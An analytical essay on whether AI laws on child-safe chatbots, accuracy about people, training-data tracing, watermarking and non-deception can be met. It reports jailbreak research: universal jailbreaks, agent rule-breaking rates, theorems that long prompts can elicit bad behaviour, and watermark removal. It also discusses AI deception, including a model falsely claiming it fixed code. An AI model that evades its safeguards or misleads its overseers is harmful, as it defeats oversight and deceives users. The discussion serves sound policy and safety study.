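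CCIA's coalition had a better argument about chatbots that the definition did cover. It pointed out that ordinary weight-loss advice might encourage an eating disorder that a child had never mentioned. It also questioned how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. Saying yes would have breached the fifth item on the list, read literally, because it would put the child's belief ahead of factual accuracy. The bill did not require factually accurate answers, although Axios reported that some critics said it did. The fifth item concerned flattering or validating a user at the expense of the truth, so an honest mistake would not have breached it.

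Whether any companion chatbot could have qualified depends on how the word "foreseeably" is interpreted. Read strictly, the clause concerned what a chatbot could do, however rarely, and everyone in the industry can foresee that a language model will sometimes misbehave. According to the bill's findings, safeguards weaken in long conversations and when users express distress indirectly, so an operator would have struggled to argue in court that such a failure was unforeseeable.

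Other evidence supported a more lenient reading. The findings condemned chatbots that "lack adequate safety protections", and Common Sense Media's fact sheet described a duty to have guardrails. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, a page on Bauer-Kahan's website, said the bill was aimed at chatbots that "exhibit harmful features", which concerns their behaviour more than their capabilities. The maxim that the law does not compel the impossible, which the California Supreme Court treats as a guide to interpreting statutes, would also have favoured this reading.

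Ordinary negligence law would have given operators more protection. As AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains, courts in negligence cases consider how foreseeable a risk was, how grave the harm might be and how burdensome the safeguards were. AB 1064 mentioned only foreseeability, so an operator that had installed every known safeguard would have had no express defence. The unpredictability of AI would not have helped operators much either, because courts generally ask whether a kind of harm was foreseeable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warns that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers cannot foresee, but an operator can know that a chatbot may encourage a distressed teenager without predicting its exact words.

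A court could therefore have read "foreseeably capable" as a standard of reasonable foresight, and critics were wrong to treat zero risk as its only possible meaning. But the text did not guarantee that reading, and an operator who relied on it would have risked $25,000 per violation. Many companies might have stopped offering companion chatbots to minors to avoid that risk. Character.AI, a leading companion service, announced a ban on users under 18 two weeks after the veto, following several lawsuits.

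### What California required instead

Newsom promised to work on another bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), Common Sense Media first joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, which they shelved after other child-safety groups objected. Legislators then built on the measure's framework. Newsom signed the resulting law, Senate Bill 1119, on 10 September 2026. The law is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide.

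SB 1119 covers more kinds of output than AB 1064 did, but compliance depends on the operator's precautions rather than the chatbot's capabilities. From July 2027, under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that allows child users must take "reasonable measures to prevent" 14 kinds of output. These include sexual material, encouragement of self-harm, expressions of romantic interest in a child, claims to be conscious and excessive praise.

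| | AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | SB 1119, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Offer only chatbots "not foreseeably capable" of the listed conduct | Take "reasonable measures to prevent" the listed outputs |
| Items listed | 6 | 14 |
| Evidence of compliance | No set procedure | Risk assessment, published safety policy and independent audits |
| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence, or $15,000 if intentional |
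| Damages for a harmed child | Actual and punitive | Actual |

The new law restores the risk assessments and audits that AB 1064 had lost. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children, take measures that "reasonably mitigate" them and document both. Operators must have their first independent audit by 2029, but those with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. An operator can therefore comply even if its chatbot occasionally produces a forbidden answer, although a court may still find its precautions inadequate.

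Some of the law's other duties don't require an operator to guarantee what a model will say. By default, the operator must switch off the chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. An engineer can check them by inspecting the software. The settings also reduce the long, personalised conversations in which safeguards tend to weaken.

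Industry groups still described parts of the bill as unworkable. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said the June 2026 draft's ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers was too vague to comply with. The final text forbids flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is easier to understand but still requires judgement. The California Chamber of Commerce called the test of severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child" nearly impossible to interpret, and that test remains in the law. Courts and auditors can gradually clarify these uncertain standards, so the complaints do not show that compliance is impossible.

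New York legislators have taken up the stricter approach. The Assembly committee noted in July 2026 that they had recently passed a chatbot bill that builds on the language of AB 1064.

### Why testing cannot show that a failure will never happen

Suppose a court had adopted the strict reading of AB 1064, and an operator had tried to prove by testing that its chatbot could not fail. If the chatbot fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that n independent test conversations will all be clean is (1 − p)^n. For small values of p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to about 0.05 when pn equals 3. After n clean trials, the operator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that

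p ≤ 3/n (approximately).

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100 million, the operator needs about 300 million trials without a failure. More testing lowers the bound, but no finite number of trials brings it to zero.

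A single failure during testing raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need about 474 million trials, with no second failure, to support the same claim. Each trial must be a whole conversation, and many must be long, because safeguards weaken in long conversations. The trials must also be independent, since a million small variations on the same script may provide little more evidence than a few hundred different conversations.

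The operator would also need another AI model to mark the results, because nobody can read 300 million conversations. If that model misses half of the violations, 300 million apparently clean trials provide only as much evidence as 150 million perfectly marked ones. If it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 conversations, people must check 3,000 transcripts. When the operator changes the chatbot, the old results no longer directly measure the new version's failure rate.

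Because of these limits, some researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want developers of powerful AI to prove mathematically that it is safe. A regulator that accepts some risk can still learn a lot from tests. If a system gets through three thousand varied conversations without a failure, the regulator can rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand, which would be a serious fault in a chatbot for children.

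### When users look for failures

The rule of three assumes that test conversations resemble a random sample of real ones, but someone trying to make a chatbot misbehave does not choose prompts at random. A prompt that defeats the safeguards might turn up once in a billion ordinary conversations, and no random test of practical size would find it. But a user who discovers it can repeat it and post it online, and the failure rate among people who copy it may be close to 100 per cent.

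The same arithmetic applies to attacks. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better, because they can use each refusal to adjust the next attempt.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies, Avnery and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved parts. Each sentence of a prompt shifts the weight between the parts. The paper proves that if the model has any chance of behaving badly, some sufficiently long prompt can make that behaviour likely, provided the two parts respond to prompts differently enough. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer therefore lengthens the prompt an attacker needs but does not rule one out.

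The theorem applies only to models that fit this description. It shows that a harmful prompt exists, but not that it is easy to find. Developers can limit the length of prompts, and they can block dangerous requests or answers with separate filters, which the theorem does not cover.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to construct models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their argument relies on the model having more computing power than the filter, which lets it recover a hidden request that the filter cannot. Glukhov, Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2023) show in *LLM Censorship* that even a perfect check on individual answers can fail, because several permissible answers may together convey forbidden information.

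These results rule out a general guarantee that some filter will work for every possible model and request, but they do not show that a particular product's filter will fail often. They are therefore weaker than Chouldechova's fairness result, which applies to every imperfect risk score whenever the groups' reoffending rates differ. A critic who cites these theorems against a rule on chatbots should also show that real users can get round the safeguards.

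The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The effort required varied widely. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

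A public competition supported by the institute produced similar evidence about AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or only about 3 per cent, but participants got nearly all the agents to break most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

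Both sets of tests date from 2025, and newer models may resist longer. But Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, and the 99 per cent success rate of Anthropic's new classifier applies only to the technique they reported. On this evidence, developers cannot at present meet a rule that nobody may ever jailbreak a system. They could meet a rule that jailbreaking it must take skilled testers at least a stated number of hours, because the institute has already measured large increases in that time.

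### False statements about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes personal data to keep it accurate. Noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, argues that ChatGPT breaches this requirement. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI told the complainant that it could not correct the date. It could block answers that mentioned the person's name, but this would also block accurate information.

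A second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, involved a far more damaging falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT about himself. It generated a false account of him murdering two of his sons and receiving a 21-year prison sentence, along with correct details such as his home town. OpenAI has since let ChatGPT search the web, and noyb acknowledged that the chatbot no longer repeated the story, but said that the false data might remain inside the model. Noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to adjust the model.

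The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which told TechCrunch in March 2025 that it was still handling the case.

When Noyb filed the first complaint, one of its lawyers said that a system unable to produce accurate results should not generate data about individuals. If that means no errors at all, chatbots would have to stop answering most questions about people. The GDPR's wording is less absolute. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, but it adds that "every reasonable step must be taken" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate given the purpose for which they are used.

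However, OpenAI cannot rely on that wording alone. In a 2024 report, the European data protection authorities' joint taskforce on ChatGPT rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. The taskforce also thought that warning users about possible errors was useful but did not satisfy the accuracy principle, because people are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as fact. OpenAI's best defence is therefore to show what it has done to prevent and correct errors. China similarly replaced a draft requirement for truthful output with a duty to improve accuracy.

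### Why language models make things up

False statements of this kind are called hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) shows that even a model trained only on true statements will produce them under certain conditions. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other information. It assumes the model is calibrated, which here means that the probabilities it gives to different kinds of statement match how often those kinds occur.

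Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them appear only once. A statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the share of facts seen once to estimate the share of future facts that will be new. Here, about 20 per cent of further birthday statements would concern facts absent from the training text, so a calibrated model must produce unfamiliar birthday statements about 20 per cent of the time. Almost all of those statements will be false, because the training text gives no basis for choosing the correct date over the 364 wrong ones.

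The lower bound on the hallucination rate is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus an allowance for poor calibration and small statistical errors. It does not apply to facts that the training data repeat many times, or to sums that a model can work out. Models are more likely to hallucinate about a private individual's life, because few texts mention it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains why models still make false statements after further training. Most tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses scores higher on average than one that admits uncertainty, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing.

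The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At confidence p, the expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the deduction is nine points, so a model that is only 80 per cent sure scores better on average by abstaining.

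A model can avoid the earlier lower bound by abstaining. A system that answers from a fixed list of checked facts, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never has to invent anything. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. It made about a third as many errors, and its share of correct answers was only two percentage points lower.

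It is therefore mathematically possible to comply with a rule against false statements about people. A chatbot could decline every question about people, but this would make it much less useful. Declining only when it is unsure and has no reliable source would prevent many errors but not all, because models are sometimes confident and wrong. For Holmen, a refusal would have been a perfectly good answer. A regulator could require chatbots to decline questions about private individuals when they have no source for the answer. This would openly restrict one use of the technology and leave the rest of the product on the market.

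## Rules that every output be traced with certainty to its source

A chatbot that searches the web can link to the page it used. When it answers from its weights alone, it has no page to link to, because training mixes the effects of billions of documents. A tracing law might require a developer to list the copyrighted works it used in training, to identify which of them shaped a particular answer, or to mark the answer so that others can tell which system produced it. Nobody can say with certainty which works shaped a given answer. Developers can search their training data for a given work and mark much of their systems' output, though both methods make errors.

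### The list that California's AB 412 required

In February 2025 California Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 412 to help copyright owners find out whether developers had trained generative AI on their work. Its sponsors included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and groups representing concept artists and voice actors. An existing California law, AB 2013, required developers to publish a general summary of their training data from January 2026, but a summary does not show whether an illustrator's particular drawing is in the data. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) explains that copyright owners cannot prove copying by similarity alone. They must also show that the other side had access to the work, and a little-known artist may be able to find that out only through an expensive lawsuit.

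The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and it then waited a year in the Senate. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the version of 28 May 2026 required developers to record every registered work they knew they had used, and to make "reasonable efforts" to identify any others and their owners. Developers also had to publish the information owners needed to make compatible "fingerprints", short codes computed from a file's distinctive features.

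The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had opposed the bill from the start. In *California's A.B. 412*, a post on the group's blog, Mullin (2025) called it "an impossible standard". In a letter to the privacy committee, EFF (2026) argued that the records a developer would need do not exist. The US Copyright Office has no list of protected works that a computer can search in bulk. It lets photographers and newspapers register many items as a group, with little information about each one. An owner may register a work after the developer has finished searching. Some posts on a public forum may be registered and others not, with nothing to mark which. EFF added that software companies can register code without showing it to the public.

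This is good evidence that no developer could compile a complete list, but the May text required developers only to record the works they knew about and to make reasonable efforts to find the rest. EFF's letter left out that limit when it described a duty to "perpetually cross-reference" works against the register. A developer could have complied with an incomplete list, although it would not have known how much searching a court would consider reasonable.

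The bill's supporters also disputed the claim that developers don't know what they trained on. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told the committee that ordinary data engineering produces records of training data as a by-product. That may be true of the files a company collected, but it doesn't address EFF's point about who owns them.

On 8 June the committee removed the list from the bill, and Bauer-Kahan accepted the change. Under the amended bill, the process would start when an owner asked about particular works. This solved most of the problem EFF had identified, because the developer would no longer have to work out who owned each item in its data.

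### Searching the data for one owner's work

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), an owner could, once a quarter for each model, send a developer the registration numbers of any number of works. The developer then had 30 days to search its training data and other relevant records for exact or "substantially similar" copies and tell the owner which works it had found. The search had to allow for changes such as cropping or a new file format. The developer had to conduct it in good faith and in a way "reasonably calculated to produce accurate and complete results".

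A developer that missed the deadline would have owed at least $1,000 a day, but it could have avoided liability by answering within 30 days of being warned that the owner planned to sue. The bill exempted models trained only on licensed works, or only on datasets that anyone could get for free.

BSA, a trade association of software companies, still considered compliance impossible. Its *AB 412 Asks Every Company That Uses AI to Answer an Impossible Question* (2026) points out that a registration number leads to a title and an author's name but not a copy of the work, so the developer has nothing to compare with its data. It adds that companies clean, replace and delete datasets as they work, sometimes because privacy law encourages them to, and may have no records for older models.

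The bill's text resolves much of this. BSA's post does not mention that a developer could ask the owner for any further information that was reasonably necessary, such as a link to the work or a fingerprint of it. Developers also had to search only the records they still maintained, so they did not have to reconstruct deleted data. The remaining difficulty is that owners did not have to hand over a copy suitable for training. A small, blurred version of a drawing might be enough for a search but useless for training. But any readable copy of a novel is suitable for training, so for books the developer might have had to rely on fingerprints or excerpts.

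The search uses old technology. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, testified at the June hearing that researchers published a method in 1993 for finding near-identical files and that storage companies sell such software today (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Bauer-Kahan described an earlier demonstration in which a non-profit searched public training datasets for particular images and learned almost at once whether they were there.

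Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that a fingerprint loose enough to recognise an altered copy will also match some unrelated works. He was right, and the number of false matches grows with the size of the search. Suppose a fingerprint wrongly matches one unrelated picture in a billion, and the training data contain 5 billion pictures. A search for one drawing would return about five false matches, which a person could check in a minute. A request covering 100,000 drawings would return about 500,000, and the developer would have 30 days to deal with them. BSA's complaint that the bill did not limit the size of a request is therefore stronger than its claim that nobody could comply. Limiting the number of works in each request would have resolved that complaint.

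Another opponent at the hearing described duties that the committee was removing that day. Chudi Iregbulem, who founded a music app with a staff of three, said the company would have to document every song its users played, publish the list and notify the owners. The bill also covered only systems that can generate synthetic content, which a program for recommending concerts probably can't do.

The privacy committee approved the narrowed bill by 6 votes to 2 and the judiciary committee by 12 to 0. On 13 August the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) held it back without a vote of the full Senate, and LegiScan's *CA AB412* records no further action. The published result gives no reason, so the bill's failure is not evidence that legislators thought compliance was impossible. Had the bill passed, a developer could have kept its model on the market by running a competent search. One that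 ignored the law would have faced damages and perhaps an injunction.

### Which works shaped an answer

At the June hearing, Senator Jerry McNerney distinguished between asking a developer what went into a model and asking where a particular output came from. Bauer-Kahan agreed that the bill concerned only what went in. None of the California, EU or Indian laws and bills compared here requires a developer to trace each output with certainty to the training works behind it, so it is a mistake to criticize AB 412 or the EU's AI Act for demanding this.

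People may still propose such a rule, since a creator who wants to be paid each time a model draws on a particular work would need this kind of tracing, though a levy or a collective licence would not depend on it. Researchers in the field of training data attribution estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output.

The usual definition is a comparison. Train a model on all the data, train another without the work in question, and see how the output differs. Suppose f measures some feature of the output, such as the probability that the model will write a certain sentence. Training involves random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The comparison therefore uses averages over many runs. If D is the training data and z is one example, the leave-one-out effect of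 z is

effect of z = E[f(model trained on D without z)] − E[f(model trained on D)]

where E means the average over the random choices. If the effect is −0.02, removing the example makes the sentence two percentage points less likely on average.

Retraining a large model for every document is out of the question, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, so researchers estimate the effect from a single trained model. Their main tool is the influence function, which comes from a branch of statistics concerned with how far one data point can shift a result. *CUPID* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for robots, uses it to approximate the leave-one-out effect without any retraining. For a model with weights θ, trained on n examples, the approximation is

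effect of z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. L is the model's error on the example z, and ∇L is the change in the weights that would increase that error fastest. H measures how strongly the rest of the training data hold the weights in place. Multiplying ∇L by H⁻¹ and dividing by n gives the small shift in the weights that removing z would cause. ∇f converts that shift into a change in the output.

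H has an entry for every pair of weights. A model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10^19 pairs, more than any computer can store, so practical methods use a simplified version of H. The formula also assumes that training ended at the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface, where a small change in the data moves the lowest point only a little. Large neural networks do not meet this condition. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reviews work showing that practical influence calculations can measure something other than the result of actual retraining. That measurement may still be useful for finding faulty training data, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who is owed money.

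### Noise and shared credit

A developer would struggle to measure the effect of one document directly, by training models with and without it. Suppose the probability of a certain sentence varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and removing the document lowers the average by a tenth of a point. For the effect to be twice its standard error, the developer needs 8 × (1/0.1)² = 800 runs with the document and another 800 without it. The privacy committee's analysis cites an estimate of $63 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At that price, measuring the effect of one document on one sentence would cost about $100 billion.

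*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) confirms the pattern in small models. Its method predicted the effects of removing single examples fairly well, but researchers could see the agreement only after averaging over a very large number of runs, because noise mostly hid the effects.

More computing power would not solve the problem of overlapping sources. If 500 newspapers print the same agency report, removing any one copy from the training data changes almost nothing, because the model learns the facts from the other 499. Removing all 500 might make the model unable to answer. A law could give all the credit to the agency, divide it equally among the newspapers or give it to the earliest copy. Each rule is defensible, and no measurement can show which is correct, so a legislature would have to choose one.

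Researchers avoid some of the noise by testing their methods on groups of examples. They retrain a model many times on random parts of the data, use the attribution scores to predict how its output will change, and calculate the correlation between predictions and results. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score, and a perfect method would score 1. Ilyas and Engstrom introduced a method called MAGIC in 2025 and reported scores close to 1 when they removed small parts of the data. *Bergson* (2026) describes a free software library for attribution and reports a repeat of the test, in which researchers retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 400 times on Wikipedia text. They obtained scores comparable to the published ones for MAGIC and two older methods.

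This is a large advance, and it weakens the claim that attribution is hopeless. MAGIC holds the random choices fixed and calculates what would have happened in one particular training run, so its results apply to the model the developer actually built. But each output needs its own calculation back through all of training, and the tests with GPT-2 covered only a brief fine-tuning stage. Applying the method to every answer from a commercial chatbot would require a calculation on the scale of the original training, repeated millions of times a day.

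An approach that requires less computation is to look for the document that most probably contains the source of an answer, without working out what would have happened if the document had been missing. *DataDignity* (2026) trains a separate program to do this from a model's internal activity and the text of the question. The task is hardest when a user has reworded or disguised the question. In these cases, the right documents appeared among the program's top ten guesses more often than with the best earlier method, by an average of 26.9 percentage points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and by less for the other models tested. A shortlist of ten may help a publisher to investigate, but it does not establish which document the model relied on.

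### Finding exact matches

Searching the training data for the words of an answer works much better. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that compares a model's answer with several trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. It highlights the passages of the answer that appear word for word in the data and shows the documents that contain them. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average. The system covers the OLMo models, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes their training data.

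*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) uses a similar tool, SimpleTrace, to measure how often models reproduce their training text. For every position in an answer, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that also appears in the data. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage it keeps.

Random seeds do not affect such a search, since a sentence either occurs in the indexed data or does not. A developer that has kept its training data could therefore comply with a rule to report word-for-word matches. But a match does not show that the document influenced the output. The model may have learned a common sentence from any of a thousand documents, or composed it without copying. If the model closely paraphrases a novel, the search may find no match. Finding a work in the data also does not help remove what the model has learned from it, which requires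 other methods.

### How a text watermark works

A third kind of rule concerns which system produced a text or image, regardless of the system's training data. For text, the main technique is a statistical watermark, which relies on word choices that make no difference to the reader.

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues (2023) proposed using a secret key and the preceding token to make a new split of the vocabulary at each step, with a share γ of the tokens on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list. The model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text.

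A person who writes without knowing the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. In a text of T tokens, that means γT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). If the text actually contains g green tokens, its score is

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

If half the vocabulary is on the green list at each step, a human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of about 4.2, which a human text would reach only about 11 times in a million. This is strong evidence about a single text, but someone who checks 10 million human texts and flags every score of 4.2 or more will wrongly accuse the writers of about 110 of them.

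Raising the threshold to 6 would remove nearly all of these false accusations, but a text of 200 tokens would then need at least 143 green ones, so more AI-written texts would escape detection. For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of T, so a text of 50 tokens with the same 65 per cent share scores only about 2.1. A threshold low enough to catch it would flag about 170,000 of the 10 million human texts. The score also falls to about 2.1 if a person wrote half of the 200 tokens and the model wrote the rest, because the human half lowers the share of green tokens.

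These figures assume that the tokens of a human text behave like independent coin tosses. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

### Why no watermark can be permanent

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman, Francati and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without noticeably reducing the quality of the text or image. The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether an altered version is still a good answer, and can make changes that often preserve quality and can eventually lead to a wide range of other good answers.

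The result follows from the need to avoid false accusations. A detector that rarely flags human work must classify most possible good answers as unmarked, so an attacker who can reach a typical good answer will usually arrive at an unmarked one, even without knowing the secret key.

The theorem provides a sound argument against any rule that a mark must survive every attempt to remove it, but not against a rule that a mark must survive a stated list of ordinary changes, such as compressing an image or correcting the spelling of an essay. It does not show that removal takes few resources or that ordinary users will attempt it. Its assumptions may also fail where a question has few good answers, or where the attacker cannot judge quality.

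### What deployed marks achieve

Anthropic began watermarking text from its Claude models in 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method chooses between likely next words using a key and the few words before, instead of a random number, and it has no fixed preference for certain words. Google DeepMind tested it on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

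According to Anthropic, a detector with the key to the mark can estimate how likely it is that Claude helped to produce a text, but it cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. It cannot identify the output of another company's model, which would have a different key. It works poorly on short passages, and on factual statements and computer code, where there is often only one right way to continue. If Claude only corrects the punctuation of a person's essay, it may make too few changes to detect. The mark will probably survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

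Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" and that text without one may still come from an AI system. On several older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The detector is available to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, but not yet to the public.

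Anthropic attaches a signed record of origin to images and some other files. The record follows C2PA, an industry standard that camera makers also use. Anyone can check the record, but taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can remove it.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often the text detector is right. Without those figures, a teacher or an employer has no sound basis for punishing someone because the detector found a mark. A regulator that wanted a measurable standard could start by requiring developers to publish both rates for texts of several lengths.

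### What the laws require of a mark

Legislators want more from the marking of AI output than engineers can deliver. The main laws on marking all address this gap, most of them by referring to technical feasibility.

| Measure | How durable or reliable the mark must be | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible | Applies since August 2026 |
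| California SB 942 | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible | Applies since August 2026 |
| California AB 3211 | "Maximally indelible" | Failed in 2024 |
| India's 2026 amendment to its IT rules | Permanent metadata or another record of origin, to the extent technically feasible | Applies since February 2026 |

Article 50(2) covers synthetic text as well as images, audio and video. Providers must mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. The article allows for the limits of each type of content, the cost of marking and the state of the art, so a provider does not break the law merely because its watermark fails on a one-line answer. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations had signed it, including several other major developers. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide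 because it has no durable way to limit it to one region.

Marking AI output is a separate duty from telling readers that AI was used. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the EU's disclosure duty for text generally covers only text published to inform people about matters of public interest. Even then, the duty does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

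California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. It does not cover text, the medium in which watermarks are weakest. The disclosure must be "permanent," which on its face is the kind of demand that *Watermarks in the Sand* rules out, but the words "to the extent it is technically feasible" turn it into a duty to use the best method available. Companies and officials can still disagree about which method is best, and each day of violation can cost a company $5,000.

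The act fits open-weight models badly. As enacted, it gives a developer 96 hours to revoke the licence of anyone it knows has disabled the disclosure. Many open-weight models have licences that cannot be revoked, and revoking a licence would not delete anyone's copy. A developer could comply by releasing future models under a revocable licence. In June 2026, legislators considered another bill on the act, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discusses in *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

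India's rules cover audio and visual material that seems real, and they require a visible or audible label as well as a hidden record of origin. A draft from October 2025 would have required the label to fill at least a tenth of an image. This was easy to do but unpopular with industry, and the government dropped it. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use appropriate technical measures to check the answer. No detector can reliably recognise unmarked AI images, so companies can comply only if "appropriate" means the best available check rather than a correct verdict every time.

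AB 3211, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, came closer to a ban. Its definition of "maximally indelible" required a watermark only to be as hard to remove as the state of the art allows, which a developer running a closed model can achieve by adding the mark on its own computers. The bill was harder to satisfy for models that people download. In the spring of 2024, its text prohibited websites from hosting any generative system that did not place such watermarks in its output. Many open-weight image models had no watermark, and others added one through a separate piece of code that users could leave out.

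A model already in circulation could stay available only if its provider either released a detector that recognised the model's output with 99 per cent accuracy or published research that "definitively" showed the model could not produce inauthentic content. General-purpose image generators can produce such content, so no research could have truthfully shown otherwise. Nobody had a detector that could reach 99 per cent on unmarked images after ordinary copying and resizing. This version's requirement was therefore impossible to meet for most older open-weight image models, and enforcing it would have removed them from hosting sites while closed services continued to operate.

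No public evidence shows that Wicks intended that result. TechCrunch reported in August 2024 that a trade group representing Adobe, Microsoft and other software companies had called the bill "unworkable" in April, and that Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it after amendments. The bill died in the Senate at the end of August. California returned to the idea in 2025 with AB 853, which from January 2027 forbids hosting sites from offering generative systems they know do not place the disclosures described in SB 942. The law again limits the requirement to what is technically feasible.

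## Rules that a developer prove a system does not deceive

Several groups of scientists want developers to show, before release, that their AI systems will not mislead the people responsible for them. A watermark cannot show this, because it may reveal that a model wrote a text but not whether the text is honest. Whether a developer can meet the requirement depends on what counts as deception and what counts as proof. For example, if a system tells a programmer that it has fixed a fault in her software when it hasn't, it may have made a mistake, or it may have misled her so that she would accept the work.

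### What counts as deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind, defines strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome". This excludes hallucinations, because a model that makes up someone's birthday does not do so to accomplish an outcome.

One scale of deception is adapted from studies of animals. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape. An opossum instinctively plays dead when something threatens it. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe her and fold, and she would play differently against someone who saw through her. Only the poker player's deception is strategic. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum.

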